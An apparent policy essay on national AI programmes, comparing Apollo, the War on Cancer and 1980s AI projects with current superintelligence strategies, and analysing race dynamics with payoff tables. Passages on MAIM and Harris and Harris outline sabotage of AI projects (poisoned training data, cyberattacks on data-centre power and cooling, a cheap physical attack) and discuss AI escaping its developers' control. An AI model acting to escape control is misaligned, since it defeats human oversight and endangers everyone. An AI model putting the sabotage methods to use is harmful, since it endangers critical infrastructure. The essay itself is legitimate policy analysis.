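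Kennedy chose the moon partly because the United States could get there first. Eight days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised that a landing would need a tenfold improvement on the Soviet Union's existing rockets, so the Soviet lead would be little advantage. NASA had been studying a moon landing since 1959, and one of its task forces had concluded that a landing by 1967 was feasible.

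President Dwight Eisenhower had rejected the same project a few months earlier. His science advisers expected it to cost between $34 billion and $46 billion and did not think it would produce enough knowledge to justify the expense. Kennedy's budget director and economic adviser told him that the money would do more good elsewhere. But Kennedy mainly wanted to restore American prestige, and landing on the moon first would do that whatever the astronauts found there. The programme cost $19.4 billion, or about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, and took 2.2% of federal spending in its peak year.

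Apollo 11 landed on the moon in July 1969, and the last crew left in December 1972. Congress and NASA could wind down the landings after meeting the goal of a moon landing. Apollo's official goals also included achieving "preeminence in space for the United States", which had no clear point of completion.

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme because politicians wanted something similar for energy. The federal government had by then spent about $118 billion on energy research over 35 years, more than on either programme, and had achieved less. Officials wanted energy sources that were varied, commercially successful and clean, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The government was the only customer for the bomb and the moon rocket, while a new energy technology had to attract private buyers. Unlike new energy technologies, AI already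 has a huge number of paying customers, so a public programme has to offer something that companies would not pay for themselves.

### The War on Cancer

President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, after calling for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken people to the moon. The act authorised about $1.6 billion over three years. Some campaigners had hoped for a cure by the US bicentennial in 1976, but the law set no date for one.

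In the mid-1980s, the National Cancer Institute adopted a much clearer target: to halve the cancer death rate by 2000. Almost everyone supported it, but by 2000 the death rate had barely fallen. It has since dropped by about a third from its 1991 peak, largely because fewer people smoke, and partly because of earlier detection and better treatment.

The cancer programme had no known route to its goal. Cancer is many diseases, and researchers made much faster progress on some than on others. Nelson noted in 2002 that medicine had found cures for Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancers but not for breast and prostate cancers. The money was still useful, since it paid for much of the biology behind later treatments. But officials did not know which experiments would work, and neither a precise target nor any amount of public support could make up for that.

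### Two AI programmes of the 1980s

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, aimed to build a computer that would draw conclusions from stored knowledge by applying logical rules, using many processors at once. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, then about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

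The engineers built the prototype. One of the project's machines had 512 processors, and a theorem-proving program ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one. The project still became known as a failure because hardly anyone bought the technology. A two-year follow-on project then adapted the software to ordinary Unix computers, which suggests that few people wanted the special hardware.

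Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reject this criticism, arguing that the project was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. They describe it as basic research for the benefit of the international community. That may accurately describe the official aim, but plans that Japanese researchers presented in 1981 also included machine translation and computers that could converse in ordinary language. Many foreigners saw the project as a bid to lead the world in computing. Britain announced its own £350 million research programme, named after John Alvey, in 1983, and fear of Japan helped win support for an American one.

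The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the American programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative. *Strategic Computing* (1983) set out the agency's plan to spend about $600 million in the first five years on "a broad line of machine intelligence technology". As an example of the inflexible computers DARPA hoped to replace, the plan described a radar failure in a recent conflict. Four aircraft approached the radar together and then split up in different directions. The radar kept jittering around the point midway between them until it lost all four, and programmers at home needed several days to correct the fault.

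DARPA chose three applications to drive the research: a robot vehicle for the army, an assistant for air force pilots and a battle management system for the navy. It also set some precise benchmarks. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, one was for a computer to understand speech in real time with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office, or 500 words in a noisy place. Such a benchmark is easy to test, unlike the goal of acquiring "a broad line" of machine intelligence for the country, which was impossible to test.

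The programme lasted ten years and cost over $1 billion. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme, describes goals that changed repeatedly and at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. After about 1990 the programme merged into a larger effort on supercomputers and networks. Its best-known product was a line of massively parallel computers from Thinking Machines, a company that sold 90% of them to federal agencies and defence contractors before going bankrupt.

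People still disagree about whether the programme failed. War on the Rocks refers to its "eventual collapse", while the reviewer of Roland and Shiman's book thinks it would be misleading to call it a failure, since it combined many kinds of research and there are few ways to measure the result. Both views are defensible because the overall aim was so vague, and there would be little to argue about if DARPA's only target had been the speech benchmark.

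| Programme | End state people could check | Known route | Agreed value | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Yes | Partly | Yes, among the few who knew | As soon as possible | First bomb test in July 1945 |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | Yes, for the landing | Yes | Enough to keep it funded | End of the 1960s | Landing in July 1969 |
| War on Cancer, from 1971 | Yes, for the later target | No | Yes | 2000, for the later target | Target missed by a wide margin |
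| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Yes, for the hardware | Yes, for the hardware | Disputed | About ten years | Prototype built but little used |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | Only for some benchmarks | Partly | Disputed | Milestones that changed | Disputed |

These two programmes do not prove that governments cannot advance AI, or that machines cannot reach the abilities the programmes aimed at. Ordinary phones now recognise far more than 10,000 words. That ability came mainly from training neural networks on huge amounts of recorded speech, whereas both programmes relied heavily on reasoning rules written by people. Their budgets were also tiny by today's standards. The largest American technology companies together now spend more in a day, mostly on data centres, than Japan spent on the Fifth Generation in a decade.

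The programmes show the danger of choosing a method too early. Japan's Fifth Generation project committed to machines designed for logical reasoning, which had little value once another approach proved more useful. A government that built a superintelligence programme around today's language models would take a similar risk, although the evidence for its method would be much stronger than Japan's was in 1982. Rivals may also respond to what they think a programme is for. Two countries hurried to compete with the Fifth Generation, which its later defenders described as basic research for everyone's benefit.

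### The Genesis Mission and the race for "SI"

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States now has to a national AI programme with a target. McKenzie (2025), writing for the American Institute of Physics, reports that members of the Trump administration compared it in scale to the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The mission aims to double the productivity and "impact" of American science and engineering in ten years. The Department of Energy plans to connect supercomputers, data and AI in a single platform with the help of its 17 national laboratories.

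Genesis aims to double the productivity and impact of research in ten years, or about 7.2% growth a year, but it is unclear what would be measured. If officials counted scientific papers per dollar spent, AI could probably meet the target by writing papers quickly, however little they added to knowledge. If officials counted new medicines in use, even an excellent programme might fail, because clinical trials take years. Impact is even harder to measure, and the headline aim doesn't include a starting figure for either quantity.

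The milestones in the order that launched the mission mostly concern the platform. Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission* lists deadlines of between 60 and 270 days for assessments and a first working version, but notes that the order has no budget and no quantitative scientific outcomes. The department announced more than $320 million in related investments the following month. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the American think tank IFP, urges the department to offer measurable outcomes and Congress to demand clarity about the mission's goals and then support it. Seeking clarity before giving support seems right, since Congress would otherwise have trouble telling whether a working platform was helping scientists.

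Officials only later began to describe Genesis in terms of superintelligence. On si.gov, a site the government set up after the renaming order, the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* calls Genesis the nation's "flagship SI-for-Science initiative" and says it will solve pressing problems "using super intelligence". The laboratories would be using the same kinds of AI as before.

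The site's main slogan sounds much more like a superintelligence goal: "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." It closely resembles the opening of the White House's earlier *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025): "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." That plan covered innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, and Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025), an opinion article, criticised it for not addressing AGI or superintelligence at all.

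According to si.gov, the country with the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and security rewards. Winning in that sense means having more data centres, models and customers than anyone else. The site's initiatives fit this reading, and include faster permits for data centres, exports of American chips and models to allies, and a competition for schoolchildren. The site sets no budget, end state or date for the race as a whole. A country can pursue leadership in AI indefinitely, as it can pre-eminence in space, and a government that is ahead can always argue that it must spend more to stay ahead.

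### What other governments aim at

China's main AI policy is AI Plus, which the State Council, its cabinet, set out in August 2025. It aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. Its targets for intelligent devices and AI agents are a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The meaning of these figures depends largely on what counts as an agent and on whether a person who uses one once a month counts as a user.

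The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for the full implementation of AI Plus. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, also said that the country should attach importance to developing AGI and to preventing risks, but it gave no date or funding figure. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Companies may therefore be trying to build superintelligence even in a country where the state focuses on adoption.

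Singapore has committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research from 2025 to 2030. The plan covers fundamental research (including work on AI that uses fewer resources), applications, and the training of researchers. The sum is large for a small country but far too little to pay for a race to superintelligence, and Singapore does not present the plan as an entry in such a race.

The European Union comes closer to naming AGI as a goal. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 expects the next generation of leading models to bring a leap towards AGI, and gives this as a reason to build very large computing centres, or "gigafactories". But the target is the centres themselves, and the EU hopes to mobilise €20 billion for up to five of them. It has no separate budget or deadline for AGI.

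Japan has one research goal that resembles an AGI target. Under its Moonshot programme, the government aims to develop AI robots by 2050 that learn by themselves, adapt to their surroundings and act alongside people. Japan's overall AI plan, which the cabinet approved in December 2025, is mostly about making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

| Government | Main target | Is AGI or superintelligence a target? | Money and dates |
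|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Genesis Mission | Science | No, although officials now call its AI "SI" | No budget in the order; double scientific productivity within a decade |
| United States: si.gov | Leadership in AI | In name only | No overall budget or date |
| China | Adoption | No, though leaders have encouraged AGI | Penetration above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
| Singapore | Research and skills | No | Over S$1 billion for 2025–2030 |
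| United Kingdom | Computing capacity and adoption | No | At least 20 times as much public AI computing by 2030 |
| European Union | Computing capacity and adoption | No, though it expects progress towards AGI | €20 billion for up to five gigafactories |
| Japan | Adoption and domestic AI | No, but it has a goal for self-learning robots | Robots by 2050 |
| South Korea | A place among the top three AI powers | Not in the headline aim | About 10 trillion won for AI in the 2026 budget |
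| United Arab Emirates: Abu Dhabi | AI throughout government | No | 13 billion dirhams for 2025–2027 |
| Saudi Arabia | Computing capacity | No | About 6 gigawatts of data centres by 2034, through the state-owned company Humain |

South Korea's target is a ranking, so it depends on what other countries do. The country could double its computing power and still fall from third place to fourth, or rise to third because a rival fell behind. Abu Dhabi's target is easier to plan for because officials can list government services and count those that use AI, though the count would not show whether the services had improved.

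Capacity targets are the easiest to verify but the hardest for rivals to interpret. A foreign government can see a data centre in satellite images and estimate how much electricity it uses. It cannot tell from the building whether the chips inside will be used to run a model that answers questions from hospital staff or to train one more capable than any before it, and the owner can switch between the two uses without moving any chips.

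## The case for a national programme to build superintelligence

No government has yet funded a programme whose declared end point is superintelligence, but several people have urged the United States to start one. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Superintelligence is feasible, and soon enough to plan for.
2. The first country to have it will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. If the United States does not build it first, a rival will.
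4. A state can secure and govern it better than companies can.
5. The state should therefore make building it an explicit goal.

The first premise is reasonable if "soon" means within a few decades. Superintelligence within a few years would require AI research to accelerate, and nobody has established that it will. The next three premises, about power, rivals and institutions, could be false even if the technology arrives early. A separate argument, based on the benefits of superintelligence, does not assume that there is a rival.

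### Who has proposed it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage", that China was still in contention, and that the free world's survival was at stake. He thought superintelligence might well arrive before 2030. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that he also predicted a shocking demonstration or accident would abruptly change the minds of officials, who would then consider measures up to nationalising the research.

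In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes this as a project to build superintelligence. The Commission did not use the word "superintelligence", but the description is fair because it defined AGI so ambitiously.

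The most detailed plan comes from Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence officers, laboratory researchers and constitutional lawyers. They propose building new, highly secure data centres and linking the project from the start to operations that disrupt rival projects.

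Harris and Harris themselves say that superintelligence may be impossible to control, that nobody can guarantee it will arrive soon, and that the government could follow many of their recommendations without a national project. Readers cannot check much of their evidence, because most of the interviewees are anonymous and the published version has many redactions.

### Whether the advantage would last

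In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and asks what a country could do with it. He concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The country would have to turn it into wealth, power and influence more cheaply than it could by other means, and this might sometimes be unworkable. If an AI designed a much better submarine in a week, the country would still need a shipyard to build it and a navy that knew how to use it.

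Stokes describes five ways in which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, control over the global flow of information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects. Several could hurt the country that develops AGI first. Its own AI might escape its control, or rapid automation might turn its citizens against one another. His argument is about human-level AI and applies less well to superintelligence, which could presumably help redesign shipyards and retrain navies.

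The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years, and theft could make a country's lead in superintelligence very short. Researchers told Harris and Harris that some single insights could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. A rival that copied the finished model would catch up at once, except for any difference in the number of chips each country had to run it. Stokes himself advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, which would make little sense if the first country's lead were secure.

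A lead could last much longer if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. If they made progress only ten times as fast overall, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year, and a rival one year behind would be ten years behind at today's pace. This is the best argument for the second premise, but it requires progress to keep accelerating and the leader to keep its discoveries secret.

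Even then, a military advantage over a nuclear power would be decisive only if it removed the threat of retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or make missile defence reliable. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), is more sceptical. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. The attacker would also need near-perfect success, because one missed submarine could destroy many cities. Superintelligence could quite plausibly give a country a large advantage, but whether that advantage was permanent would depend on several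 further conditions.

### Whether China is racing for the same thing

China's government has endorsed the development of AGI, but its main AI policy is about adoption. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, while policymakers and the industry as a whole concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. He attributed this focus partly to limited access to computing power and capital. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) likewise cites constraints on the industry as well as government policy. Some of China's restraint may therefore be involuntary, and might end if its chip supply improved.

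There is also evidence that China is pursuing AGI by a different route. *China's Embodied AI* (2025), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, documents official support for AI in robots and drones, partly for commercial reasons and partly as a path to AGI. An analyst who looked only for very large language models could miss this. Stokes finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. Rendall and colleagues similarly judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

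Harris and Harris disagree and say the race has already begun. They cite a Chinese investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, which they value at about $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, or $137 billion without the adjustment. They suggest this could be the first move in a national superintelligence strategy. It could just as easily be a plan to put AI in every factory and hospital, since both would need the same data centres.

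Company announcements are not much better evidence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute answered calls for a moratorium by citing Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a route to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. American companies have announced the same ambition without making it US government policy.

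The premise that a rival *will* build superintelligence could still be true, because a country that is not racing today may start later. American behaviour could affect that decision. A Chinese planner who took the White House's talk of a "race for Super Intelligence" literally would have better evidence of an American race than American planners have of a Chinese one. Officials have a chance to reduce the confusion, since the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

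### Whether a state would do it better

Harris and Harris make a strong case that the companies' security is poor. In November 2024 they toured an AI data centre that had cost about $2 billion with former special forces operators, one of whom described a way to destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The head of security thought repairs would take at least six months, perhaps a year. Harris and Harris put the cost of such an attack at $20,000 to $30,000 and say cheap additions to the building would block the simplest versions.

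The supply chain has weaknesses too. Nearly every server has a small controller that monitors temperature and power and works even when the server is off. It could give an attacker deep access. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of these controllers. Many electrical substations contain Chinese parts that could serve as back doors.

A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have allowed someone to copy the weights of the company's most valuable model. He said managers knew about the flaws and left them open for months. A researcher at one laboratory said colleagues jokingly called it "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. Companies that compete on speed have little reason to fix such problems if the fixes slow them down.

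A government would not necessarily be much better at keeping secrets. Spies passed secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union despite the project's military security and remote sites. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading laboratories are foreign-born, many of them Chinese nationals. Strict vetting would exclude some of the people a national project needs. Harris and Harris propose faster clearances and a larger programme for admitting foreign experts. Hendrycks and colleagues think that protection against another superpower is implausible anyway, and that removing Chinese researchers would send their skills abroad.

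The government would also start with far less money and expertise than the private sector. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), Washington put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. A national project would have to take over the leading companies, hire them or pay them to change direction. Harris and Harris do not say which it should do.

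Deciding who controls the finished system is a harder problem than preventing theft. Harris and Harris want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. But *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that a system powerful enough to dominate other countries would also let its controllers dominate their own. A government already has an army and a police force, so it is not obviously a safer owner than a company.

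The government could follow most of the security advice without a superintelligence programme. It could warn laboratories about specific threats, send experts to test their data centres and buy more components from American factories, whatever the companies were building. Harris and Harris also argue that secure data centres would be useful even if superintelligence were decades away, much as the fibre-optic cables of the dot-com boom later carried the modern internet. These are good reasons for the state to protect AI research, but advocates have to rely on the race to show that the state should also direct that research towards superintelligence.

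### Medicine, growth and the cost of waiting

A country could want a national programme for the benefits of faster technological progress, even if it had no rivals. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think it likely that continued growth in AI would bring "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade". If that included medicine, people now in middle age might get treatments that would otherwise come long after their deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so delaying such treatments could mean many more deaths.

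Delay could also save lives if developers used the time to make the system safer. Suppose that superintelligence could prevent every death, and that losing control of it would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive. About 60 million people would die during a year's delay, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing control by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. If superintelligence could prevent only some deaths, a smaller reduction would be enough. The benefits are therefore a good reason to want superintelligence eventually, but they are a reason to hurry only if extra time would add very little safety.

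The promise of new medicines is also hard to reconcile with the argument from rivalry. A cancer drug can help patients in any country, wherever it was invented, so if superintelligence mainly produced benefits of this kind, coming second would not be so bad. Companies already have a strong incentive to develop profitable treatments. A public programme would do more good by paying for treatments that few patients can afford, such as drugs for diseases of poor countries, and it could do so without trying to be the first to reach superintelligence.

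### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They want the United States to compete in AI, but they reject a bid for monopoly because they expect rivals to stop it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It is supposed to work like this:

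1. A state starts a project that could give it sole control of superintelligence.
2. Rivals find out, through satellites, hacked phones or informers.
3. They see a threat to their survival either way. If the project succeeds, its owner can dominate them, and if its owner loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger.
4. They sabotage the project, starting with methods that are hard to notice, such as corrupted training data. If those fail, they attack power and cooling systems openly through computer networks, then perhaps fire missiles at data centres or threaten other targets.
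5. Because every state expects this response, none makes an all-out attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default. A state could try to protect its project by burying the data centres, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could also attack before the work was finished. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, accept inspections and avoid fortifying their projects. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable.

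The cheap attack that Harris and Harris describe supports the claim that data centres are easy to damage. Harris and Harris want to remove such weaknesses, but Hendrycks and colleagues would regard a serious attempt to do so as a provocation. A government that followed the first plan would weaken the deterrent that the second depends on.

Critics doubt that states could detect a dangerous project in time, since satellite images do not show what a data centre's chips are doing. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. If the breakthrough came from better algorithms on existing chips, there might be no new building to see. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a state could spy on most companies using only one unknown flaw in an iPhone or an office messaging program. They also suggest that AI inspectors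 could examine a project's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement. That might work eventually, but each side would first have to trust the inspector.

Another difficulty is deciding where to draw a red line, because AI research could become automated gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a distinct event. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully autonomous AI research from research that AI merely assists. Suppose that people make 10% of a laboratory's decisions this year, 5% next year and 2% the year after. A rival that waits until people make none of the decisions may act too late, while one that acts at 10% would be attacking the laboratory for something its own companies probably do too.

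Sabotage also has to deter a rival without starting a war, and these aims conflict. Covert attacks are less likely to start a war, because training runs often go wrong anyway and engineers may blame a bug. But a victim that doesn't recognise the attack will repair the fault and carry on, undeterred. Open attacks make the threat clear but invite retaliation. Their effect might also be modest. If a country had ten similar data centres, losing one for six months would remove only a tenth of its capacity, and an attack on all ten would look like the start of a war.

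Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. They add that either might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the other's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. States would therefore be more willing to attempt sabotage late, when the stakes on both sides are highest, than early, when it is safest. This makes MAIM a poor basis for long-term stability. The threat of sabotage is still a serious problem for the proposed programme, because a rival could start a dangerous crisis even without a reliable plan for sabotage.

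### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman do not ask whether superintelligence really would give a decisive military advantage. They accept that it would, accept that states are rational and well informed, and argue that a race would then be self-defeating. If the winner could disarm everyone else, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it finished. They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

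- China does not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China is not racing, and the main reason for an American race disappears.
- The United States hides how far it has got. This is unlikely, given the size of the data centres and the number of people involved.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and neither side can spare time for safety.

The same assumptions increase the danger of losing control. Slow improvement would give other countries time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap. That would leave little time to test methods of control, and losing control of a system that could defeat every army would be more dangerous than losing control of a weaker one.

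Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

This is a good reply to anyone who believes both that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that racing for it would be safe. It has less force against someone who expects a large but limited advantage, since rivals would have less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing for superintelligence. Whether the race is a trust dilemma also depends on how much a state wants to win and how likely it thinks a disaster is.

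### When racing pays

A simple example shows how much depends on these two numbers. Every country loses 100 points if control of superintelligence is lost. Otherwise, the first country to build it gains 20 points and the other loses 20. The chance of losing control is 10% when only one country races. When both race, haste raises it to 15%, and each country is equally likely to be first, so the gains and losses from winning cancel out on average. If both hold back, neither gains or loses points. In each cell of the table, country A's expected result comes first.

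| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −28, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, −28 | −15, −15 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −15 by racing and −28 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does B, although both would be better off if neither raced. With these numbers, the advocates of a national programme are right that racing is in each side's self-interest without an enforceable agreement.

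Changing the assumptions changes the advice. In each row below, the chance of losing control is half as high again when both countries race.

| Chance of losing control with one racer | Value of being first | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | Race (8 against 0) | Race (−15 against −28) |
| 20% | 20 | Hold back (0 against −4) | Race (−30 against −36) |
| 20% | 50 | Race (20 against 0) | Race (−30 against −60) |
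| 40% | 20 | Hold back (0 against −28) | Hold back (−52 against −60) |

Only the second row is a trust dilemma. When being first is worth 20 points, racing against a rival that holds back is the worse choice once the chance of losing control exceeds about 17%. When it is worth 50, the threshold is 33%. Two officials who agree about the danger could therefore give opposite advice because one cares more about winning.

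Katzke and Futerman think even a mild preference for mutual restraint is enough to create a trust dilemma. They assume that states want safety, not domination, so a country gains nothing by racing alone. In the first table, racing alone would then be worth −10 instead of 8, and A would hold back if it trusted B to do the same. But some advocates want more than safety. Harris and Harris hope for a "decisive – possibly permanent – advantage", and a country that values such an advantage has a reason to race even when its rival does not. China would also have trouble telling whether an American programme was defensive.

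The trust needed also varies with the payoffs. With Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. With the payoffs in the second row above, that chance would have to be above 60%. Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification need not be close to perfect therefore depends on mutual restraint being far better than a race.

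Roussel and colleagues use a more detailed model. A country that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure they base loosely on surveys of experts, and a country that pauses runs none. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, racing is the best choice in the model if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each country should pause whatever the other does. Between these values, they face a trust dilemma. The model probably makes pausing look better than it is, since no pause could remove all the risk, and it treats the race as a single decision. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, instead models the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China.

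The model of Roussel and colleagues also counts against the argument that the United States should race because it is ahead. Suppose that one country would have an 88% chance of being first if both paused, and that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win is good. That country should pause even while the other races, because it has little to gain from extra speed. The country behind should keep racing, because speed is its only hope of winning. A secure lead is therefore a reason to slow down, but Harris and Harris believe that the United States has no lead until it stops the theft of its research.

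## The case that superintelligence is the wrong goal

Some people object to superintelligence as a policy goal without fearing it, or even thinking it possible. For example, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that AI companies have no idea how to build such a machine and that larger language models won't be nearly enough, yet he thinks the attempt can still do damage. Other critics expect very capable AI but want governments to aim at something else.

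Critics make four arguments against superintelligence as a goal: it is too vague to manage, it takes attention and money from more useful work, it makes people who want different things seem to agree, and it assumes a mistaken view of how technology changes society. The arguments are independent, so a government could reject three of them and still have reason to drop the goal.

### A goal nobody can audit

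A programme's supporters and critics need to be able to agree on whether it has reached its target, and superintelligence has no agreed test.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a Stanford course on the social and economic impact of AI, argues against a ban on superintelligence in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He objects that no clear line separates current systems from superintelligent ones, or research that leads to superintelligence from other advanced AI research. An auditor of a programme to build superintelligence would have the same problem. If a laboratory spent $50 million on improving models' long-term memory, the auditor could not tell whether the money had gone towards superintelligence or towards a better office assistant.

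People managing a vague goal tend to adopt a measurable substitute. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly used a different test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. That test is measurable, but a company could pass it by selling a fairly ordinary assistant to enough people.

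Defenders of the goal can answer that "cure cancer" was vague too, yet the War on Cancer paid for useful research and later adopted a measurable target. A superintelligence programme could likewise set milestones and lose its funding if it missed them.

In AI, however, milestones have often meant less than people expected. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 Knight Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives examples. Researchers pursued the Turing test for decades because they assumed that a machine able to pass for a human in conversation would be humanlike in other important ways. Language models can now arguably pass it, but much of what researchers expected did not follow. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to climbing to what looked like the summit and finding a higher one behind it. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of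 people taking the American bar exam, but this revealed little about whether it could practise law, because much of a lawyer's most important work, such as preparing a filing, has no single correct answer to mark.

One of the cancer programme's milestones was a fall in the death rate, which is worth having even if nobody ever finds a cure. A high score on an AI test is valuable only if it leads to something else. The cancer analogy therefore supports milestones that would be worth reaching even without superintelligence, such as an AI that can repair security flaws in hospital software. But such a milestone would justify its own funding, so a government could pursue it without mentioning superintelligence.

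### What the goal might displace

*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy 2023), written for the Carnegie Endowment, presents an early version of the argument from diversion. It argues that officials have limited time, money and political capital, and that if they devote a disproportionate share to a speculative machine, they will neglect existing problems such as unreliable software, invasions of privacy and growing inequality.

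O'Shaughnessy gives two examples from 2023. The White House had negotiated voluntary commitments with leading AI companies, but these covered only models more powerful than any then available, so they largely did not apply to the products the companies were selling. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a licensing scheme to Congress that was "not for what these models are capable of today", and dismissed questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also worries about who will take part in the debate, because treating superintelligence as a security threat moves decisions to bodies like the National Security Council, where civil rights groups are not represented.

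Parts of the essay now look weaker. O'Shaughnessy doubted that companies could keep improving AI by adding data and computing power, and suggested that superintelligence might be only science fiction. After the AI results of 2026, it is harder to dismiss all attention to the subject as disproportionate. The point about limited time and money does not depend on those doubts, and later critics have repeated it. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) responds to President Trump's remark at the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. It argues that such terms distort people's understanding and misdirect public concern, and it applies this criticism to both utopian promises and fears of rogue machines.

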